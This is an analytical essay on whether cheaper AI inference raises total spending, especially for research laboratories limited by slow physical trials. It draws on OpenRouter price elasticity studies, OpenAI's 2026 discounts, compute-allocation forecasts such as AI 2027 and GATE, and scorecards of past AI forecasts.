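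Real bids would be less accurate. A wealthy laboratory can outbid a poor one with a better idea, and an overconfident AI agent may bid too much for everything. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that some scientific results have a value that money can't express. But charging for each day on the microscope gives an agent's owner a reason to sort its proposals before submitting them. If proposals are free, the agent can submit 10,000 of them and leave the sorting to someone else.

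Sharing failed experiments more widely could also save trials. Laboratories seldom publish experiments that didn't work, so others may repeat them. Tomašev and colleagues discuss putting an economic value on negative results. If five laboratories would each have tested the same useless compound, publishing the first result would save four tests. Companies may still prefer to keep their failures private so that competitors spend money on the same tests.

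A comment on Blekhman's article suggests a simple way to check whether AI chooses trials well. A laboratory could test two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones over many screens. If the low-ranked candidates succeed just as often, the ranking isn't worth paying for. The test uses some laboratory capacity, but little compared with what years of following a bad ranking would waste. Ginkgo's rounds of random selection were a rough version of this test, though too much else changed between rounds for a clear comparison.

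Laboratories can also use machine reasoning while a slow trial is still running. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes AI continually reviewing hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose the experiments. A laboratory with 1,000 open hypotheses and 50 new results a year would have 50,000 combinations to review, which would cost $5,000 at ten cents each. If the price fell to one cent, the laboratory would have to make each review ten times as thorough, or think of ten times as many hypotheses, to keep spending the same amount. With only 50 results to work from, it would eventually run out of useful questions.

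## Market data on how buyers of inference respond to price

Public data on the inference market mostly cover software developers and companies that use AI in office work, so they provide little evidence about laboratories. They can still show whether buyers in general have a price elasticity above 1, which would mean that total spending on inference rises when its price falls.

### One model at several prices

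*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from hundreds of AI models, and records of firms that use models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. But the average price buyers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models. They paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

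Better models usually cost more and also attract more users, so simply comparing price with use would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues therefore studied open models, which any company with enough chips can download and run for customers. More than 20 companies host some of these models, often at different prices. The estimates use 32,539 daily observations and also account for differences between hosts in speed, delay and maximum input length.

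| What the estimate compares | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Changes over time among hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts. Its 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the estimate doesn't establish that the elasticity is above 1.

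Even an elasticity of 1.11 would not imply a Jevons paradox for the whole market, because when one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model and may use no more tokens than before. If every host cut its price, none would gain customers this way. The elasticity of total demand must therefore be smaller than 1.11, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that it is probably too small for a Jevons paradox in the short run.

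OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm. Even so, an estimate of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies selling the same model. Many developers may not notice small daily price changes, so the estimate could miss how they would respond to a large, lasting one.

The abstract of the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, mentions neither the earlier elasticity estimate nor the Jevons paradox, and it gives no new estimate. It describes only OpenRouter data, although the earlier estimate didn't depend on the Azure records. The journal article repeats that buyers have used falling prices to move to more capable models, according to passages the blogger asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

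### OpenAI's summer discounts

In July 2026, OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, the mid-range; and Luna, the cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, developers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list price for Luna by about 80% and for Terra by 20% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). With both reductions, Luna cost about 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less.

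OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discounts with daily use in the 19 days before them. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, using the prices in force from 30 July. Every figure except the elasticity is a multiple of its earlier value.

| Model | Price | Tokens per day | Spending per day | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
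| Luna | 0.1 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Terra | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sol | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | none, as the price didn't change |

Spending on Luna and Terra rose after they became much cheaper. This is consistent with a Jevons paradox but doesn't establish one, because spending on one model can rise while total spending falls.

Suppose developers buy 1,000 million tokens a day at $1 per million, including 10 million from one small model. That model's price falls to 10 cents per million, and its use rises to 138 million tokens a day, which is an elasticity of 1.14. If 120 million of the extra 128 million tokens replace tokens from other models, total use rises by only 0.8%. The small model's revenue rises from $10 to $13.80 a day, but total spending falls by 12%, from $1,000 to about $884.

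On OpenRouter, Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. According to OpenRouter, about three quarters of this gain came from competitors' models and the rest from other OpenAI models. But use of most competitors' models grew during the discounts, even though competitors' combined share fell.

Separating new demand from switching requires an estimate of how much OpenRouter's total would have grown without the discounts. OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that the total grew by at most about 15%. If that total would have grown by 12% anyway, less than a third of the tokens Terra and Luna gained were new demand. If it would have grown by only 6%, all of those tokens could have been new demand.

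Earlier growth in use makes a 12% rise plausible. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) reports that weekly use rose from 3.23 trillion to 9.89 trillion tokens between August 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, use would grow by about 12% between the middle of the comparison period and the middle of the discounts. Use of undiscounted Sol grew by 11%. These figures suggest that most of the gain came from switching, though growth may have slowed since February.

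Some of the new demand on OpenRouter may also have moved there from other sellers. A company already buying Luna directly from OpenAI could get half off by buying it through OpenRouter. OpenRouter would record new tokens even though the company was running the same model for the same work. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of global monthly AI use at around 2% and describes its users as heavy buyers looking for savings. Such buyers are unusually likely to switch for a discount. Demirer and colleagues found that most Azure customers that used more than one model still gave over 90% of their use to a single model.

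The prices of Terra and Luna doubled when the half-price offer ended, but their combined use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the discounts. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models came back in that period. In a post about the results, OpenRouter attributed the higher total mostly to a few very large accounts. When a few accounts affect the total so much, the timing of one company's project could matter more than the price.

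However, a cheap model can bring in new demand. Demirer and colleagues examined the 2025 launch of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app. It gained a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week, while use of the other leading models followed its previous trend. They conclude that the launch expanded the market. The new tokens could still have replaced tokens developers had been buying outside OpenRouter.

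### From one product to total demand

Lisk, a student at New York University, tried to estimate the price elasticity of demand for models. Individual list prices barely moved, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products. A product's average price can change when users switch between its models, even if list prices stay the same. Lisk estimated an elasticity of 0.78 for these products.

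Lisk had to estimate the elasticity without knowing the size of the market outside OpenRouter. The figure of 0.78 is based on the assumption that the whole market was twice as large as the use Lisk observed. If it was 1.5 times as large, the elasticity would be 1.10. We therefore can't tell from the data whether spending on one of these products would rise or fall after a price cut.

The same model gives a much smaller response if every product becomes cheaper at once. A 1% cut in all prices raises total use on OpenRouter by a percentage equal to the model's price coefficient multiplied by the outside share of the market. With Lisk's main figures, that is 0.211 × 0.5, or about 0.1%. Most of the 0.78% response to a 1% cut in one product's price therefore comes from buyers switching from other products.

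The 0.1 figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of total demand. It depends directly on the assumed outside market, and Lisk's method removes week-to-week changes that affect all products equally, including a general fall in prices. The preferred estimate by Demirer and colleagues also excludes price changes shared by all hosts of a model, because it compares those hosts on the same day.

Price differences between models don't solve this problem. Tunguz (2025), an investor, notes that open models have kept a fairly steady 22% to 25% of OpenRouter's market despite costing 10 to 100 times less than closed ones, and interprets this as weak price elasticity. The steady share shows that many buyers won't switch models for a lower price, perhaps because closed models are more reliable or better suited to their work. But those buyers might use far more tokens if their preferred model became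 cheaper.

### Rising tokens and falling prices

Token and spending totals for the whole market avoid the problem of switching, because a buyer who changes models is still counted. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Buyers therefore used 5.5 times as many tokens and spent about 2.75 times as much. If the lower price caused all of this growth, the elasticity was about 2.5.

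But AI models also improved during the year, more people started using them, and users gave them larger tasks. The table shows how the estimate changes if some of the growth would have happened even at a constant price.

| Growth in tokens at a constant price | Further growth caused by the lower price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 times | 2.5 |
| 2 times | 2.75 times | 1.5 |
| 2.75 times | 2 times | 1.0 |
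| 4 times | 1.4 times | 0.5 |

The main question is whether use would have grown more than 2.75-fold without the price cut. Use on OpenRouter tripled in half a year while list prices for individual models hardly changed. But the platform was attracting new customers, and the number of active models in Lisk's data rose from 31 to 51, so use may have grown faster there than in the wider market.

More detailed records would help separate the effect of lower prices from that of more capable models, but not completely. Some new users come because AI has become affordable, so they are part of the response to price. Others come because a new model can do something they need. A company that starts using a model for a large task may be responding to both.

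The estimated elasticity also depends on which price is used. The thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4's level of capability was about 32-fold a year. If that is the relevant price, a 5.5-fold rise in tokens gives an elasticity of about 0.5. If the relevant price is the average paid on OpenRouter, which stayed roughly constant, the growth can't be a response to price. All these calculations count tokens equally, whether they come from a better model or an older one.

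The Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index, which has doubled since late 2025, is an average price weighted by expenditure (Salas, *LLM Token Expenditure Index*). Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, treats it as a measure of total spending and calls the doubling a Jevons paradox, but the note under Slok's chart defines the index as a price per million tokens. The doubling therefore suggests that buyers moved to more expensive models or paid more for the same ones. Total spending could have risen or fallen.

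Large increases at individual companies are similarly hard to attribute to price. The FinOps Foundation attributes rising use to elastic demand and cites AT&T, whose use grew from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day. That increase came after AT&T deployed multi-agent systems. Cheaper tokens may have made those systems affordable, but the company might have deployed them anyway once they worked well enough.

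Data from the summer of 2026 suggest the opposite. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a business spending management company. The average price its customers paid fell by 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. In August, the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%.

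From 1 August to early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's. If the heaviest spenders had price cuts in that range, they used between 15% and 45% more tokens per employee. The method behind Bain's 2.5 would put their elasticity at only about 0.6 to 0.8. This estimate is no more reliable than Bain's, because companies were also limiting employees' use of AI and steering them towards cheaper models. Switching to cheaper models lowers the average price a company pays, so the fall in price was partly a result of the companies' own choices.

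A few companies can also dominate such averages. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the top 1% of firms spend $7,450 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $11.38. The average may therefore double with little change at a typical firm.

A shortage of chips can hide demand altogether. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* describes rising prices for the most capable models and cites Nvidia's statement that cloud providers have no AI chips left to rent. If a provider is already running every chip it has, a lower price leads to longer queues or stricter usage limits instead of more tokens. High demand can also raise prices, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

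### Time to adjust and the cost of a finished task

Buyers may respond much more to a price cut after a year than after a day. A developer can send requests to a cheaper model at once, but a hospital may first have to retrain staff, change its procedures and get regulatory approval. Demirer and colleagues give this example in a journal article, in a passage that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*. They also note that factories took a generation to reorganise around electric motors. The low short-run elasticity is therefore compatible with a Jevons paradox over several years.

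Budgets can also make the short-run response misleading. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee, according to Rogelberg. An employee who always reaches the cap has an elasticity of exactly 1, because halving the price doubles the number of tokens $1,500 can buy. The employee's long-run response depends on whether Uber raises or lowers the cap after seeing what the extra tokens achieved.

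A temporary discount may make the long-run response to price look larger than it is. A company that plans to analyse its archive at some point in the year has good reason to do so while tokens are half price. Its use then jumps during the discount and drops afterwards, but its total for the year stays the same.

Over a longer period, a research laboratory can also buy equipment. If cheap reasoning produces more promising experiments than the laboratory's microscopes can handle, the laboratory might have another microscope after a year. A study lasting a few weeks would measure the response to price with the number of trials fixed and miss this expansion.

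The price of a token also differs from the cost of completing a task. Ramp finds that businesses pay much less than list price, partly because providers charge less for input they have already processed. But the number of tokens per task can rise faster than the price per token falls. Bain reported that tokens per query rose as agents took on more complex work.

Suppose a company's agent uses 1 million tokens per attempt at $10 per million and succeeds a quarter of the time. A year later, the price per token has halved, but a better agent uses 4 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. The cost of an attempt has doubled from $10 to $20, while the average cost of a finished task has fallen from $40 to $25. If the company still completes 100 tasks, its token use rises 25%, from 400 million to 500 million, and its bill falls from $4,000 to $2,500.

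Buyers presumably care most about the cost of a finished task, but there is little public data on it. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens. Those prices would be more useful than token prices for estimating demand, as long as the definition of a completed task stayed the same.

### Buyers who wait for physical trials

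No published estimate isolates buyers whose work has to wait for physical trials. OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests by subject, and Demirer and colleagues found that science requests went to more capable models, on average, than requests in any other category except programming. But the science category would include a student's physics question and probably leave out a biologist's program for controlling a microscope, which would be counted as programming. The categories also contain no information about experiments.

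An estimate would need records of inference spending per trial in each field. Suppose two laboratories each run 50 trials a month and spend $100 on inference per trial. When the price of tokens halves, the first laboratory still runs 50 trials because its equipment is full, but it spends $120 on each. The second has spare equipment, so it runs 80 trials and spends $75 on each. Both laboratories' monthly spending on inference rises from $5,000 to $6,000, so both have a price elasticity of demand for tokens of about 1.26.

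Total spending doesn't show that the two laboratories responded in opposite ways. If the second laboratory's equipment reaches capacity at 80 trials, its spending may fall after the next price cut.

Researchers would therefore need to know, for each laboratory and month:

- how much inference it bought from every supplier, and at what price
- how many trials it started and finished, with their cost and wall-clock time
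- whether trials were waiting for equipment, materials, patients or staff
- how much it spent on human reasoning

Some of this information already exists. *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, uses OpenRouter records of tokens, dollars and users. Those records could be used to separate greater use per customer from growth in the number of customers. OpenAI has published figures for inference per researcher, which could be converted into inference spending per experiment if the number of its experiments were known.

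Price cuts would still coincide with better models, so the best evidence would come from a randomised trial. A funder could halve the price of inference for some laboratories chosen at random and leave it unchanged for the rest. The subsidy would have to cover every supplier, or laboratories might switch to the discounted one. If use at a typical laboratory varied by a factor of about 2.7 for other reasons, 67 laboratories in each group would be enough to estimate the elasticity to within about 0.5. Comparing elasticities between fields, or between laboratories with full and idle equipment, would take several times as many. The trial would also need to last at least a year, since a chip team with a 12-week loop completes only about four loops a year.

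## Forecasts of demand for reasoning compute

Until someone runs such a trial, forecasters have to project demand for inference from trends in chips, spending and token use, or from a model of the whole economy. Few of these forecasts include slow trials, and those few are about AI companies, where the trial is a training run.

### A planner for the world's chips

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which AI gradually automates people's work. Users can change its assumptions, so it produces scenarios instead of a single forecast. An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, other equipment and research on better hardware and software. The planner tries to maximize long-run consumption, and buys computing power only because automating work leaves more to consume.

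The planner also divides the available computing power between training and inference. Training makes the best model more capable, so AI can do more kinds of task. Inference runs copies of the model, which act as extra workers on the tasks AI can already do. It can also make up for a smaller training run, because a model that thinks for longer can do harder tasks. In GATE, multiplying the inference per task by ι improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by

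ι^(1/*m*)

where *m* is between 1 and 2. At *m* = 2, a model that uses 100 times as much inference can do what would otherwise take ten times as much training. This stops working after a few factors of ten, and the planner then has to train a larger model.

The best split of compute between training and inference depends on which tasks limit economic output. If AI already does some tasks cheaply and the remaining tasks complement them, running more copies of the AI adds little output. The planner gains more from training, which lets AI take over the remaining tasks. This applies the weak-link argument from Jones and Tonetti's simulations to the allocation of chips.

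GATE does include slow physical work, but in the supply of chips. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, so chips in the model become more expensive when the world's stock grows quickly. With illustrative values of 3 for the exponent in the cost formula and one year for the adjustment period, doubling the stock within a year makes each new chip cost 2.3 times as much as it would without this friction, and tripling it makes each cost 4.3 times as much. The stock also shrinks by about 30% a year as chips fail or become obsolete.

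In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take, and can invest before the benefits arrive. Real investors don't know this. In an optional version, the planner is uncertain and therefore invests more cautiously.

GATE leaves slow trials out of the demand side. Its hardware and software improve as the planner spends more on research, with diminishing returns but no wait for prototypes or test runs. AI in GATE can't automate general scientific research, so the model's demand excludes inference that a drug company buys to plan its trials. Epoch AI acknowledges that data from physical experiments can be especially costly to gather, and that leaving data out of the model could make automation look too fast. GATE also has no market prices, so it can't show how purchases respond when inference gets cheaper.

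### How AI 2027 divides a company's chips

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how the leading company would use its chips. In this forecast, the company's computing power grows 60-fold, from the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. The last column of the table combines this growth with the change in each use's share.

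| Use of the chips | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Growth in chips, 2024 to late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 30-fold |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 66-fold |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 525-fold |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 360-fold |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 24-fold |
| Monitoring AI | 2% | 2% | 4% | 120-fold |

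This forecast explicitly includes a shortage of trials. Dean expects AI researchers to become so plentiful that experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Their share of the company's chips stops at 6% because running more of them would take chips from the experiments they need. The number of chips running AI researchers still grows 360-fold, mostly because the company has many more chips. With a fixed stock, it would grow only sixfold.

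Dean calls the division a best guess and doesn't derive the 6% from an estimate of σ. The published estimates of σ are compatible with much larger and much smaller shares.

But the shortage barely slows research in the scenario. Between early and late 2027, the chips available for experiments grow a little over fivefold, while the research speedup from AI rises from 4 times to 2,000 times. Researchers would have to learn vastly more from each experiment, which is a much stronger assumption than any the scenario makes about how chips are divided.

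Dean's forecast of the number of chips has been accurate so far. Dean predicted that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these, which fits Dean's forecast that the leading company would average 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026.

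Spending has grown faster than Dean expected. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Dean forecast $30 billion in the division of chips and $40 billion in a separate table of company finances.

The division has held up less well. Dean gave experiments 4% of OpenAI's chips in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of them. Much of this gap probably comes from definitions, since Dean counted attempts at a next-generation model as training runs, whereas Epoch AI treated unreleased models as experiments. The totals for research are closer. Dean's four research categories add up to 65%, and a summary on Longterm Wiki puts OpenAI's 2024 computing bill at about $7 billion, with $5 billion (71%)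 for research and development and $2 billion for inference.

The definition matters for the rest of the forecast because if experiments already used most of the chips in 2024, their share can't grow almost ninefold by late 2027. Epoch AI has found that the final training run accounts for only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company that needs more chips for experiments therefore can't get many by giving up final runs.

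Customers may also keep a larger share of AI companies' computing than Dean expected. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so roughly 40% of that spending went to serving its models. Dean put the leading company's share at 30% that year and expected it to fall to 13%. A company that earns money from every customer request has a strong reason not to cut the share that far.

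Dean's allowance of $1.2 billion for AI researchers, which is 4% of $30 billion, looks about right for 2026. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, so the average must have been at least $3,260. Over 250 working days that is $815,000 per person, so a research staff of 1,500 would use $1.2 billion a year. The true cost is probably lower, because OpenAI doesn't pay list price and its researchers used much less earlier in the year.

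The value of the inference that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, total use would rise from $1.2 billion to $38 billion a year in about five months. That is about three quarters of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing power in 2026, so growth will have to slow within a year. The share of OpenAI's computing budget that this use settles at would be good evidence of how much OpenAI values extra thinking compared with extra experiments. OpenAI already says that computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, which is the mechanism in Dean's forecast.

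### Five times as much on experiments

A participant in an online forum similarly predicted that once AI does much of the work of AI research, a company will probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference for the AIs doing the research. The ratio could be much higher if long reasoning turns out not to help much.

The supporting example gives each researcher 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, at $2 an hour:

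2,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 365 days = $35,040,000 a year

The original comment refers to "2k gpu hours", which would cost only $4,000, but its arithmetic is for 2,000 GPUs running all year. At a ratio of five to one, a researcher with 2,000 GPUs could use up to $7 million of inference a year.

Most of OpenAI's researchers use far less inference, in dollar terms, than experiments on 2,000 GPUs would cost. The experiments would cost 58 times as much as the $600,000 of inference the median researcher uses in a year, and six times as much as the $5.75 million used by a researcher at the 90th percentile.

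But 2,000 GPUs per researcher is generous, since OpenAI's 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for only 850 people, even with none left for customers or final training runs. With 500 GPUs each, experiments would cost $8.8 million per researcher, and inference for someone at the 90th percentile would already cost about two thirds as much. The heaviest users may therefore have passed the five-to-one ratio, unless OpenAI also gives them far more chips for experiments than it gives their colleagues. It might, since a company has good reason to give more chips to the people who learn most from them.

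Dean's figures for late 2027 imply a ratio of 5.8 to one, but they are weak support because both are judgements. Dean's ratio also varies a lot before that, falling from four in 2024 to 1.5 in 2026. If the ratio did stay fixed, spending on reasoning would rise and fall with spending on experiments. A shortage of experiments would limit spending on reasoning, but a larger supply of chips would raise both kinds of spending.

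### Longer thinking or larger tasks?

Forecasts of inference demand also depend on how much computing power each task will need. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that AI progress increasingly comes from letting models think for longer. Developers pay for training once, however many people use the model, but each use adds to the cost of inference. If better performance requires 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems as capable as a person could cost more to run than a person costs to employ.

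Ord supports this by comparing one of Anthropic's reasoning models with an earlier model that was probably its starting point. On three tests of mathematics and science, between 63% and 92% of the improvement came from longer reasoning, and the rest from better answers at the same length. Developers train models to reason well through reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that developers would need 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

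Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that new, difficult tasks are often expensive at first, but that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one of OpenAI's models needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

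Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold estimate, because Ord read it from a chart with no numbers on the horizontal axis and because better training methods can change the result considerably. The evidence for falling costs has weaknesses too. Companies often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and these models tend to do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't do complicated tasks well.

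These positions are compatible because Ord mainly considers the best model available each year, and Epoch AI mainly considers how the price of a given level of ability changes over time. A laboratory that always uses the newest model for its hardest problem could pay more every year, while one that repeats the same analysis pays less each year.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a model may use more tokens because it is doing more work. Suppose a model does a task for $5 that a person would do for $100. If next year's model does a $1,000 task for $50, it costs ten times as much per task but still only 5% as much as a person. If it instead needs $50 for the original $100 task, it costs half as much as a person, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive.

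Redwood Research calls only the second case inference scaling, and that case can't continue for long. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. A commenter on the article suggests checking whether the cost of inference per task doubles faster than the length of the tasks AI can complete. If it does, AI is becoming more expensive relative to people.

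In research, Ord's argument implies that laboratories with the most expensive trials will be the first to buy the best reasoning. Suppose an analysis costs $50,000. It is worth buying before a fabrication run that costs $4 million, including the delay, if it lowers the chance of a wasted run by at least 1.25 percentage points, but it is never worth buying before a $1,000 assay. If Epoch AI's fastest rate holds, the same analysis will cost $500 in two years and might be worth buying even before some assays. Falling costs would spread demand from a few expensive trials to many cheap ones.

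A laboratory could also wait for reasoning to get cheaper, but slow trials make waiting expensive. If the price of reasoning falls tenfold per year, postponing the $50,000 analysis for 12 weeks saves about $20,600, but a chip company that loses $250,000 for each week of delay would lose $3 million over those 12 weeks.

Redwood Research's distinction affects how forecasters should estimate the inference that long research projects need. In the 12-week chip loop, three weeks are reasoning and nine are fabrication. An AI system that takes over the whole loop needs enough inference for three weeks of human work, because it needs little while the factory makes the chip. A forecast based on 12 weeks of work would overstate demand fourfold.

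### Newer forecasts of inference demand

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is the most detailed recent forecast by a research institute. It estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It bases the demand figure on Google's token counts and an estimate for all AI companies, and the capacity figure on the number of Nvidia's newest chips and how fast they could run one large open model.

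Those chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that AI agents often make. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as Apple and Meta do. Even at the top of that range, capacity for short requests would meet demand for about a year and a half at these growth rates. For long requests, demand could already be eight times capacity.

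The forecast does not model laboratory work. In it, demand grows because more people come to use AI as intensively as engineers at large technology companies do now. Those engineers can often test their work by running it, so their use may be a poor guide to how much AI a biologist would use while waiting a month for each result.

Capacity for the kind of work agents do has since grown faster than Epoch AI assumed, with Epoch AI estimating a 4.6-fold increase in a year as of November 2026. OpenAI's July price cuts and Ramp's figures both show tokens getting cheaper, so prices aren't clear evidence of a shortage either. There could still be a shortage for the most capable models, because Epoch AI had expected a shortage to push everyday users towards cheaper models, which would lower the average price.

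The analyst firm Futurum forecasts spending instead of tokens. It expects inference spending in the AI platforms market to reach $106.8 billion by 2030, or 71.7% of infrastructure spending in that market, with training taking the rest (Futurum, 2026). That is growth of about 36% a year from its 2025 figures. If the number of tokens grew tenfold a year, spending could grow this slowly only if the average price per token fell about sevenfold each year. The average price buyers pay has fallen much more slowly, so either growth in tokens will slow sharply or Futurum's category covers only a small part of demand. The part of the forecast that divides spending between training and inference doesn't mention slow physical trials.

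The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. That is an average of 108 gigawatts. Dean forecasts that AI data centres alone will need 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Electricity totals combine inference with training and ordinary computing, so they can't show how much reasoning people will buy.

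Chip sellers and cloud companies have an interest in high forecasts, but their forecasts aren't always too high. Dean quotes two from 2025. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, expected AI demand to grow by 50% a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected a 1.6-fold increase. If TSMC meant the number of chips, that growth combined with the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency would roughly double the computing power sold each year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's data.

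The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026). Axios says that use is growing faster than costs are falling and calls this a Jevons paradox, but better models, rather than falling costs, may have caused much of the growth. Some of the money pays for power contracts and maintenance instead of new chips.

AI companies' commitments to buy computing power are larger still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, Anthropic would take 20 years to use that much computing power, or about two and a half years if its spending keeps growing fourfold a year. The commitments show what Anthropic expects to need for customers and research together, but they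 are not evidence that the demand will arrive.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projection to 2031, but it draws heavily on Dean's work, so its agreement with AI 2027 adds little support. It starts from supply chains and data centre projects, and its estimate of the world's total compute doesn't take physical trials into account.

### How earlier forecasts have scored

AI progress has mostly been faster than forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

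Revenue was one of the largest surprises. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* examines a well-known 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Using figures from spring 2026, it judged AI revenue to be well behind the $100 billion a year he had sketched, with the most generous estimate at $60 billion. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that estimate by a wide margin, so a review written then might have reached a different verdict.

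AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at 58% to 66% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. At 65% of the original pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and slower growth in chips and staff could delay it further. In their later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the forecasters moved their expected dates slightly earlier again.

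Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the AI 2027 model before its release and predicted that AI would take longer to surpass human programmers than in the model, because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. This is slight evidence against strong bottlenecks in programming, where tests are quick, but the forecasters may instead have been wrong about commercial incentives or government intervention.

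Forecasts of investment have been more accurate than forecasts of capability or revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' investment has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. Investment is easier to predict because companies announce it in advance and need years to build data centres. Specific events are harder to predict. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it published from 2018 to 2025.

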